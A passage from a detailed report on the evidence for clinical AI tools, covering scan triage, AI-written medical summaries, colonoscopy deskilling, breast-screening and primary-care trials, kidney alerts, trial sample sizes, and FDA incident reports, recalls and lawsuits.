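| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

New scans of all kinds arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. The time saving was statistically significant only during working hours, and its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 39 minutes.

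These times come from imperfect records. Staff entered the time of each scan by hand, and Thompson and colleagues discarded 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the report appeared to predate the scan. Some of the remaining times are probably wrong too, though less obviously.

Flags can save far more time on scans that nobody expects to be urgent than on emergency scans, which already go near the front of the list. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, used software to move routine head scans to the urgent list when it detected a possible haemorrhage. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the scans it moved and 512 minutes for routine ones, according to the review *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU*. Thompson's group cite a study of clots found by chance on scans ordered for other reasons, in which the median reporting time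 fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148.

The software may be weakest on the scans where a flag would help most. Willemink also describes a study by Chavoshi and colleagues of a commercial haemorrhage detector on 101,944 head scans at 17 hospitals. The detector's specificity was 97.6%, but its sensitivity for outpatients was only 72.2%, and it was less likely to detect small or older bleeds. Outpatient scans often wait longest to be read, so a scan with a missed bleed can go unread for hours.

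Reordering the queue can also make that wait longer. If the software flags a fifth of all scans on the busiest list in the example, flagged scans wait 11 minutes and all the others, including any with a haemorrhage the software missed, wait 110 minutes instead of 90. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, warn of dangerously long delays when software sends missed cases to the end of the list. A hospital can limit this risk by setting a maximum wait, after which a scan moves up regardless of what the software found.

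The queue may not fully explain the Alabama result. Reading a head scan takes much less than 147 minutes, so there was time to save, but part of the delay may have come after a radiologist first opened the scan. For example, a radiologist might phone the emergency doctor about a bleed at once and sign the report an hour later. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* describes a study at another hospital. After it introduced AI, the average time to a report rose from 60 to 63 minutes, but the time until someone communicated a haemorrhage fell from 70 to 63 minutes. Measuring only report times would have missed this possible benefit.

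How the software delivers the flag may also matter. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, found that haemorrhage reports came sooner when the software itself moved the scans up the list. A flag that leaves the order unchanged works only if the radiologist notices it and interrupts other work. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports that radiologists opened haemorrhage scans sooner with Aidoc's software, so the Alabama result does not generalise even to all uses of that company's tools.

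### Errors in AI-written records

Language models that draft or summarise medical records can introduce mistakes that a later reader takes for facts. AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026) describes one such tool, Epic's Inpatient Insights, which condenses a hospital patient's notes and results so that clinicians can review the record faster.

In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic's summary tool across the seven hospitals of the Mount Sinai system. The results here come from Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The tool produced 706 summaries covering 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an AI system to split the summaries into single statements and check each one for invented content. They used 35 summaries to develop and validate it, then ran it on the other 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven per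 summary.

Yesil Science calls all the flagged statements fabricated, but the evidence doesn't establish that. In the validation set, the checker disagreed with physicians on nine of 295 statements. If all nine were false alarms and the same rate held elsewhere, the checker's mistakes would account for about three of the 12 percentage points. The validation set came from only five summaries, so the checker's true accuracy is uncertain. The rate also doesn't measure severity, because a slightly wrong date and an invented drug allergy each count as one statement.

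The rate also doesn't count omissions. The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat a great deal, so this may not be a fault, but a summary with no invented statements could still leave out the only note that mentions an allergy. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% had the same meaning as the first version. Two doctors who request a summary of the same patient may therefore get summaries that differ in meaning.

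Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch such errors. In a survey of users at Mount Sinai, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

A trial in a children's emergency department measured how well doctors check AI drafts. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes how researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents drafted by a language model or assembled from standard templates. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them, with these results for two kinds of error:

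| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 |

None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the reviewers rated as seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Families understood the two kinds of document equally well.

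The two rows probably differ because an added claim stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, whereas a wrong expansion replaces something that belongs in the record. A hospital that counted edits would have found that doctors changed 83% of the drafts and might have concluded that they were checking carefully. To find the remaining errors, it would have to compare the signed documents with the original notes.

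Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem at NYU Langone Health in New York, described in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, the pilot covered 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI versions. This fits the laboratory evidence of automation bias, although junior doctors may also edit less when a draft is well written.

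A ten-week pilot at Stanford gave more reassuring results. Epocrates reports that 11 hospital doctors received AI drafts by email overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. The researchers concluded that the safety risk was minimal and the time savings modest, and that the drafts might reduce burnout. However, the doctors reported the safety outcomes themselves, and doctors can report only the errors they notice. The doctors in the children's emergency department missed 16 of the 22 wrong expansions.

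### Colonoscopy without AI after AI arrived

Software can also affect patients whose doctors are not using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the centres used the software only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

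Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the software and were less focused without it.

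The fall was mainly in less serious growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and doctors found six cancers before the introduction and eight after it. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful change.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The result held after adjustment for sex and age (above or below 60). That adjustment could not remove differences the centres had not recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing for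 37% of patients.

The doctors may also have been more rushed, with nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the same length of time. Faster examinations could lower the detection rate without any loss of skill. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the instrument.

Chance may have exaggerated the fall. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points, and unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). The fall was also concentrated among the five women doctors, whose rate fell by 15.1 points. The 14 men's rate fell by 2.9 points, which could have been due to chance. This is no reason to think that women are more susceptible, since the groups were small and the women started from a much higher rate.

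The results with AI are harder to reconcile with loss of skill alone. Budzyń's group cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If only unaided performance had declined, colonoscopies with AI should have detected adenomas at least as often as the doctors had before. The rate with AI was 25.3% (186 of 734), below the original 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or a busier schedule would lower the rates both with and without AI.

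Budzyń and colleagues instead argue from the same figures that trials comparing colonoscopies with and without AI will overstate its benefit if regular use makes doctors worse when they work without it. In their data, AI appears to add 2.9 points over colonoscopies done without it in the same period, but to offer no gain over those done before it was introduced.

Other experts are cautious about blaming AI. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says other factors might have influenced the findings. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a later study by Okumura and colleagues, describes signs that doctors who use AI in colonoscopy learn from it over time.

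Three months seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, so reduced attention is a more plausible explanation if AI did cause the fall. Attention might recover within days if the software were switched off, while a lost skill would need retraining. To test whether AI or a change in patients caused the fall, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then have all of them work without it on similar patients.

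### Separating the software from other changes

In a before-and-after study, the measured effect of the software includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding a comparison group that the software could not have affected. Suppose the average reporting time for head scans falls from 60 to 45 minutes after a hospital buys a haemorrhage tool, while the time for abdominal scans, which the tool does not examine, falls from 60 to 50. If both times would have changed by the same amount without the tool, the tool saved 5 minutes, and something else, such as extra staff, saved the other 10.

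In Chicago, nights and weekends provide a partial comparison of this kind. A change that affected reporting at all hours should have reduced reporting times then too, but they barely moved. However, a change in daytime staffing could have produced the same pattern as the software. The number of people reading the scans rose from 63 to 72 between the two periods. The period with AI also ran from around the end of 2019 to April 2022, so it almost coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed both the patients and the workload.

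A few sites cannot represent hospitals in general either. The Alabama and Chicago studies each covered one hospital, and the fall in detection varied widely among the four Polish centres. A result can also go out of date when the vendor changes the software. The Alabama scans date from 2021, so a hospital considering the current version would need to measure its own reporting times before and after installing it.

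## Trials that measure patient care

A randomised trial can show whether a system helps on average, because other changes at the hospital should affect both groups equally. It is much harder for a trial to show which patients or clinicians the system fails.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the strongest evidence for clinical AI comes from MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund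 University.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from a 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

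| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Some accounts of the trial give slightly different detection rates because they use an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. In that analysis, Sánchez reports, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

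The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was their aim. They did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%.

Sensitivity in this trial could rise without any fall in interval cancers, because it was the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 screening cancers and 82 interval cancers with AI, and 262 and 93 without it. Radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

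Even the largest reduction compatible with the data, 35%, would mean only about 33 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 76 extra cancers, if missed, would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early, while others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The position paper favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Slow-growing cancers can also have these features, so longer follow-up is needed to tell the two apart.

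Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer, which has not spread beyond the duct or lobule where it began. The more worrying kinds of interval cancer were also less common with AI. For example, 38 interval cancers were larger than two centimetres with AI, compared with 48 without it.

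These breakdowns are reassuring for large groups of women. But a group with 5% of the women would have had only about four interval cancers with AI and five without it, too few to detect even a doubling. The averages could also hide harm to women whose cancers the software scores as low-risk, because only one radiologist reads their mammograms instead of two. To measure that harm, researchers would have to run the software on the control group's mammograms too and compare the low-scoring women in the two groups.

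### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship. During a visit, Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes for mistakes in the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool's introduction at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI funded the study, and some of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

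Within each clinic, Penda randomly chose half the clinicians to have the tool. For the others, the software recorded its alerts but did not display them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI, first month | Reduction with AI, main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
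| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The main-period results imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

But the physicians judged written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some visits may have looked better only because the notes were fuller. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance.

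In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

### Alert design and staff coaching

Clinicians had to request advice from the first version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda redesigned it to run whenever a clinician finished a section of the record. It then showed one of three signals:

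- a green tick if it found no problem
- a yellow bell, which the clinician could open or ignore
- a red pop-up for a serious concern, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing

In an early design, the software checked the notes only when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

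Even with this design, clinicians at first often left flagged problems unresolved. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the software's last check of at least one section still produced a red alert. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then appointed experienced users in each clinic as coaches, showed clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues', and praised those who used the tool well. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

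Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also revised the alerts during the first month and fixed a fault that had made them slow to appear. The main-period results also don't isolate the effect of the software, because only clinicians with the tool received coaching about their alerts. A hospital that bought the software without the coaching might see results closer to the first month's.

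The average also hid differences between clinicians. Among the best tenth of clinicians, the share of visits left in red fell from 20% or less to zero. Among those with the highest shares, it rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues think these clinicians may have disengaged from the tool.

The researchers judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented two deaths. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the hidden software had recorded several red alerts. In the group with it, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died although the software had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. The infant's case occurred early in the first month, when alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

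### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

A later trial of AI Consult measured an outcome closer to what patients care about. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. Three of the researchers worked for Penda and had taken part in the first study. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering a missed diagnosis or other safety event. Family physicians decided whether each case counted as a treatment failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

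Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions because the two groups had different mixes of patients. For example, 23% of patients in the AI group attended the Zimmerman clinic, compared with 9% in the control group. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit.

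The physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve, perhaps partly because clinicians relied on the tool too little. Of 1,000 red alerts the physicians reviewed, 918 gave advice that was safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The trial provided no extra incentives to use the tool. Some of the control clinicians may also have learned from the tool during the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began, and this would reduce the difference between the groups.

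The same review rated 42 of the 1,000 alerts as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) evaluated the version in use in 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). The final notes included 67 such recommendations. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone after the advice. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from its first version had found no harmful advice. At a true rate of 7.8%, an audit of that size would almost certainly have found some, so the reviewers probably applied different standards or saw different versions.

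Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. A trial can find no effect on average even when the tool helps a patient like this one or harms another through an unsafe alert.

Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect differed between adults and children, weekdays and weekends, or day and night. But only 356 patients came at night, and treatment would have failed for seven or eight of them at the overall failure rate. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, calls the tool "safe" in its announcement. Agweyu and colleagues also use the word, but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harm. Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went to hospital. A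 later calculation suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Other randomised trials from early 2026 tested different uses of language models. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one designed with the community it serves. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared usual care with care assisted by AMIE, an experimental Google system. These tasks are so different that researchers cannot simply pool these patients with the Kenyan patients to look for a harm that affects a small group.

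### Kidney alerts and deaths at two hospitals

Wilson and colleagues (2021) did find signs of harm in one group in an older trial of a much simpler system, an alert for acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). The software applied a fixed rule, not one learned from data, to levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Doctors use similar rules to define the condition, so false alerts were not the main concern.

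Researchers randomly assigned 6,030 hospital patients with kidney injury to have an alert sent to their clinicians or to receive usual care. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had died, started dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. The alert appeared to make no difference.

The results were much worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients. There, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the usual care group, or roughly 60 deaths compared with 33 if the groups were about equal in size.

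A hospital should take this result seriously because the outcome was death and the difference was large. The researchers had also planned in advance to examine each hospital's results, so they did not find the pattern by trying every possible grouping. If the alert had no effect, a result this extreme would be rare (*p* = 0.003), and even 20 independent comparisons would have only about a 6% chance of producing at least one.

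This is still weak evidence that kidney alerts kill patients at non-teaching hospitals in general. With only two such hospitals, the cause could be something else they shared, such as staffing, or a problem at just one of them. The most alarming of several results also tends to exaggerate the true effect, because it stands out partly by chance. Nobody has found an explanation for the deaths. Clinicians who received alerts took some actions for kidney injury more often, but this did not appear to account for the deaths. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson asks whether clinicians gave too much intravenous fluid or were distracted, and concludes that there was no "clear culprit".

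Other trials have not settled the question. A 2015 trial, also by Wilson's group, found no overall effect in about 2,400 patients at one centre. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports one warning sign, more dialysis on surgical wards. A later analysis of the same trial, described in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, suggested that older patients, women and people with lower initial creatinine might benefit most. Each analysis picks out a different group, so at least some of the patterns are probably due to chance.

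*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but they were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis. The pooled average cannot rule out extra deaths at a few hospitals.

The kidney studies also show why randomisation matters. Seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes for patients with alerts, but the first three randomised trials had less favourable results.

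### How many patients it takes to find a harm

Researchers choose the size of a trial so that it has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting the effect they expect. This chance is the trial's power. For a comparison of two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 10% of patients have a bad outcome under usual care, and the researchers expect an AI system to reduce this to 8%. They need about 3,210 patients in each group, or 6,420 in total.

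Now suppose the system reduces the rate from 10% to 8% for 95% of patients but raises it to 15% for a group that makes up the other 5%. The overall rate with AI is then 8.35%, and the trial has about a 63% chance of reporting a statistically significant benefit.

The harmed group has about 160 patients in each arm, with 24 bad outcomes expected with AI and 16 without it. Even if the researchers examine the right group, they have a 27% chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, they would need about 683 of these patients in each arm. Since these are 5% of all patients, the whole trial would need about 27,300 people, more than four times the number recruited.

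That calculation assumes they know which group to examine. If they have to search 20 groups and use a stricter significance threshold to limit false discoveries, the total rises to about 52,000. It is higher for rarer outcomes. The Kenyan researchers expected a failure rate of only 2% and planned their trial to detect a halving of it, so they had little chance of finding a harm confined to one patient in 20.

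Researchers can reduce the number by recruiting more patients from a group they already have reason to worry about. They can also check that group's results during the trial. Coons reports that Wilson's team planned an interim safety analysis at the non-teaching hospitals in its next trial, with an outside board to decide whether the study should continue.

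## Incident reports, recalls and lawsuits

A harm that is too rare for a trial to detect can still become known if someone reports an injury, a manufacturer recalls a device or a patient sues. In the US, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions linked to their devices, and doctors and patients can also send in reports. Hospitals also report mistakes in confidence to patient-safety organisations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal documents that outsiders would not otherwise see.

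### Reports to the FDA

A Reuters investigation in February 2026 found at least 1,401 FDA reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the agency's list of 1,357 products that use AI (Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). At least 115 of the reports (8%) mention a problem with software, an algorithm or programming. The rest may concern parts of the device unrelated to AI, or the people who filed them may not have known that AI was involved.

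Most of these accounts are unconfirmed. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that a report alone cannot show who or what was to blame.

According to at least 16 reports, heart monitors made by Medtronic, which use AI to reduce false alerts, failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed or to "user confusion", and said no patient was harmed. But the company declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

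A report can also describe a fault before it hurts anyone. One alleged that Sonio Detect, AI software for prenatal ultrasound, mislabeled parts of the fetus. It mentioned no harm, and Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

### Recalls and earlier testing

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an incident report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. The correction may be a repair, a software update or a warning to users, so a recalled device often stays in use.

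Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). These are the main causes the manufacturers gave:

| Cause | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
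| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

The categories do not separate faults in the AI from faults in the rest of the device. A physical hazard is unlikely to come from a model, and a measurement error could come from either a model or a faulty sensor. The researchers counted each recall once for every device it covered, so the number of separate faults was lower than 182. According to Healthcare Brew (2025), a spokesperson for the US health department said it "is not able to confirm" the figures.

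Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share reported for all devices that entered the market by the same route. Part of that difference may be due to timing, because the comparison devices were authorised between 2008 and 2017, while many AI devices were too new in 2024 to have had a late recall. The early peak still seems real, because it also appears in an analysis that allows for how long each device had been on sale. In that analysis, the chance of at least one recall was 3.4% within one year and 8.2% within five. The first year therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the five-year figure, compared with the one-fifth expected if recalls had come at a steady pace.

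Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is similar to one already on sale. The older product need not contain AI, and the manufacturer usually does not have to test the new one on patients. Lee and colleagues used the FDA's public summaries to sort devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on past data and those tested prospectively. After adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If manufacturers recalled 4% of the validated devices, for example, this would mean that they recalled about 10% of the others.

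This link does not prove that testing would have prevented the recalls. A manufacturer may have tested a device without reporting it in the public summary, and the untested devices may have differed in other ways, such as having more hardware that could break. MedTech Dive quotes Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, saying that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. This is weaker evidence than the odds ratio because few AI devices, recalled or not, have undergone trials.

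The study also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead these companies to launch products too early. The companies may also sell far more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault. The researchers adjusted for several differences between devices, but not for the number sold or how often hospitals used them. A company that looks hard for faults will also issue more recalls than one that ignores them, and the study could not count faults that companies fixed in ordinary software updates.

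Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective tests or grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Either change would give the agency more evidence to review while it has fewer specialists. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 people in the unit that assesses AI devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before.

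### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

TruDi is a navigation system for operations inside the nose and sinuses, close to the base of the skull and the arteries that supply the brain. It uses the patient's scans and instrument tracking to show on a screen where each of the surgeon's instruments is. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

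TruDi had then been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. According to Tuoi Tre News, the agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, another patient's skull was punctured at the base, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

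That is roughly nine times as many reports a year as before, but nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons had used the older version in 10,000 operations and the newer one in 125,000 (both numbers are invented), both versions would have the same rate of eight reports per 10,000 operations. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems after hearing about others.

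Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth in June 2022. She alleges in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and that an injury to her carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, led to a clot and a stroke. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell.

The same surgeon performed a similar operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and she had a stroke that day. She alleges in a lawsuit that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to get the new technology to market quickly, and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it. She also alleges that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether he gave that warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. The surgeon was a paid consultant to Acclarent.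 His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the continuing litigation.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. It says the FDA reports show only that a surgeon was using the system when something went wrong.

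Nobody has established that the AI caused either stroke or any of the other injuries. The AI functions that Acclarent described identify anatomy and plan a path, while most of the reports concern the displayed position of an instrument. A wrong position could come from the AI, the tracking equipment or the way staff set up the system. The surgeon could also have misjudged a correct display.

Before suing, Ralph tried to find out which of these had happened. She asked a court to make Acclarent answer questions and produce documents, so that she could decide whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or the device. The trial court agreed, but an appeal court overturned the order in June 2024, two weeks before her deadline for suing the company. The judge wrote that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed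 the burden (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). By then, two years after the operation, her lawyers were still trying to learn which company had supplied the AI, though Acclarent had offered to name it in a sworn statement.

Acclarent was less successful in a later dispute. On 21 September 2026, Texas's Fifth Court of Appeals refused the company's petition over the disclosure of blacked-out passages in documents from a lawsuit, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The ruling was procedural, and the court did not decide whether the company was at fault or whether its technology had injured anyone.

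### ECRI's network and the contents of a useful report

The FDA's database is a poor fit for much of the software hospitals now use, because tools that draft notes or summarise records are often not regulated as medical devices. A doctor who finds an invented allergy in a summary may have no obvious place to report it. One response came in August 2026, when ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, extended its reporting network so that hospitals and other providers could also report AI errors and risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

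How much anyone can learn from such a network depends on what the reports contain. "The AI missed a collapsed lung" is not enough to tell an investigator what to fix. A useful report would record at least these details:

| Detail | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings, such as the alert threshold | Whether the fault is still present after an update, and whether other hospitals are exposed to it |
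| Input | Whether the image was poor or a test result was missing, and whether the same input produces the error again |
| Output, and when it appeared | Whether the software was wrong, or right but too late |
| What the user did | Whether the clinician followed the output, overrode it or never saw it |
| Outcome | Whether the patient came to harm, and how badly |

Staff need to save these details at the time, since the vendor may replace the software before anyone starts to investigate. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends that hospitals record the software version, its output and the team's response, and that their purchase contracts require the vendor to help with investigations. A record of what appeared on the screen could have shown whether the clinician in the first Nairobi study saw the red alerts for the infant who died.

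Reports would also need to describe the patient and the setting. Ten hospitals might each report one missed collapsed lung, and these would look like unrelated mistakes unless the reports recorded that none of the patients had a chest drain. With that detail, an analyst could suspect the hidden stratification described earlier.

### Why reports do not give a failure rate

Researchers need the number of failures and the number of uses to calculate how often a system fails, and incident reports supply neither. The number of uses should be easier to obtain, because software can log every time it runs and regulators could ask vendors to publish the totals.

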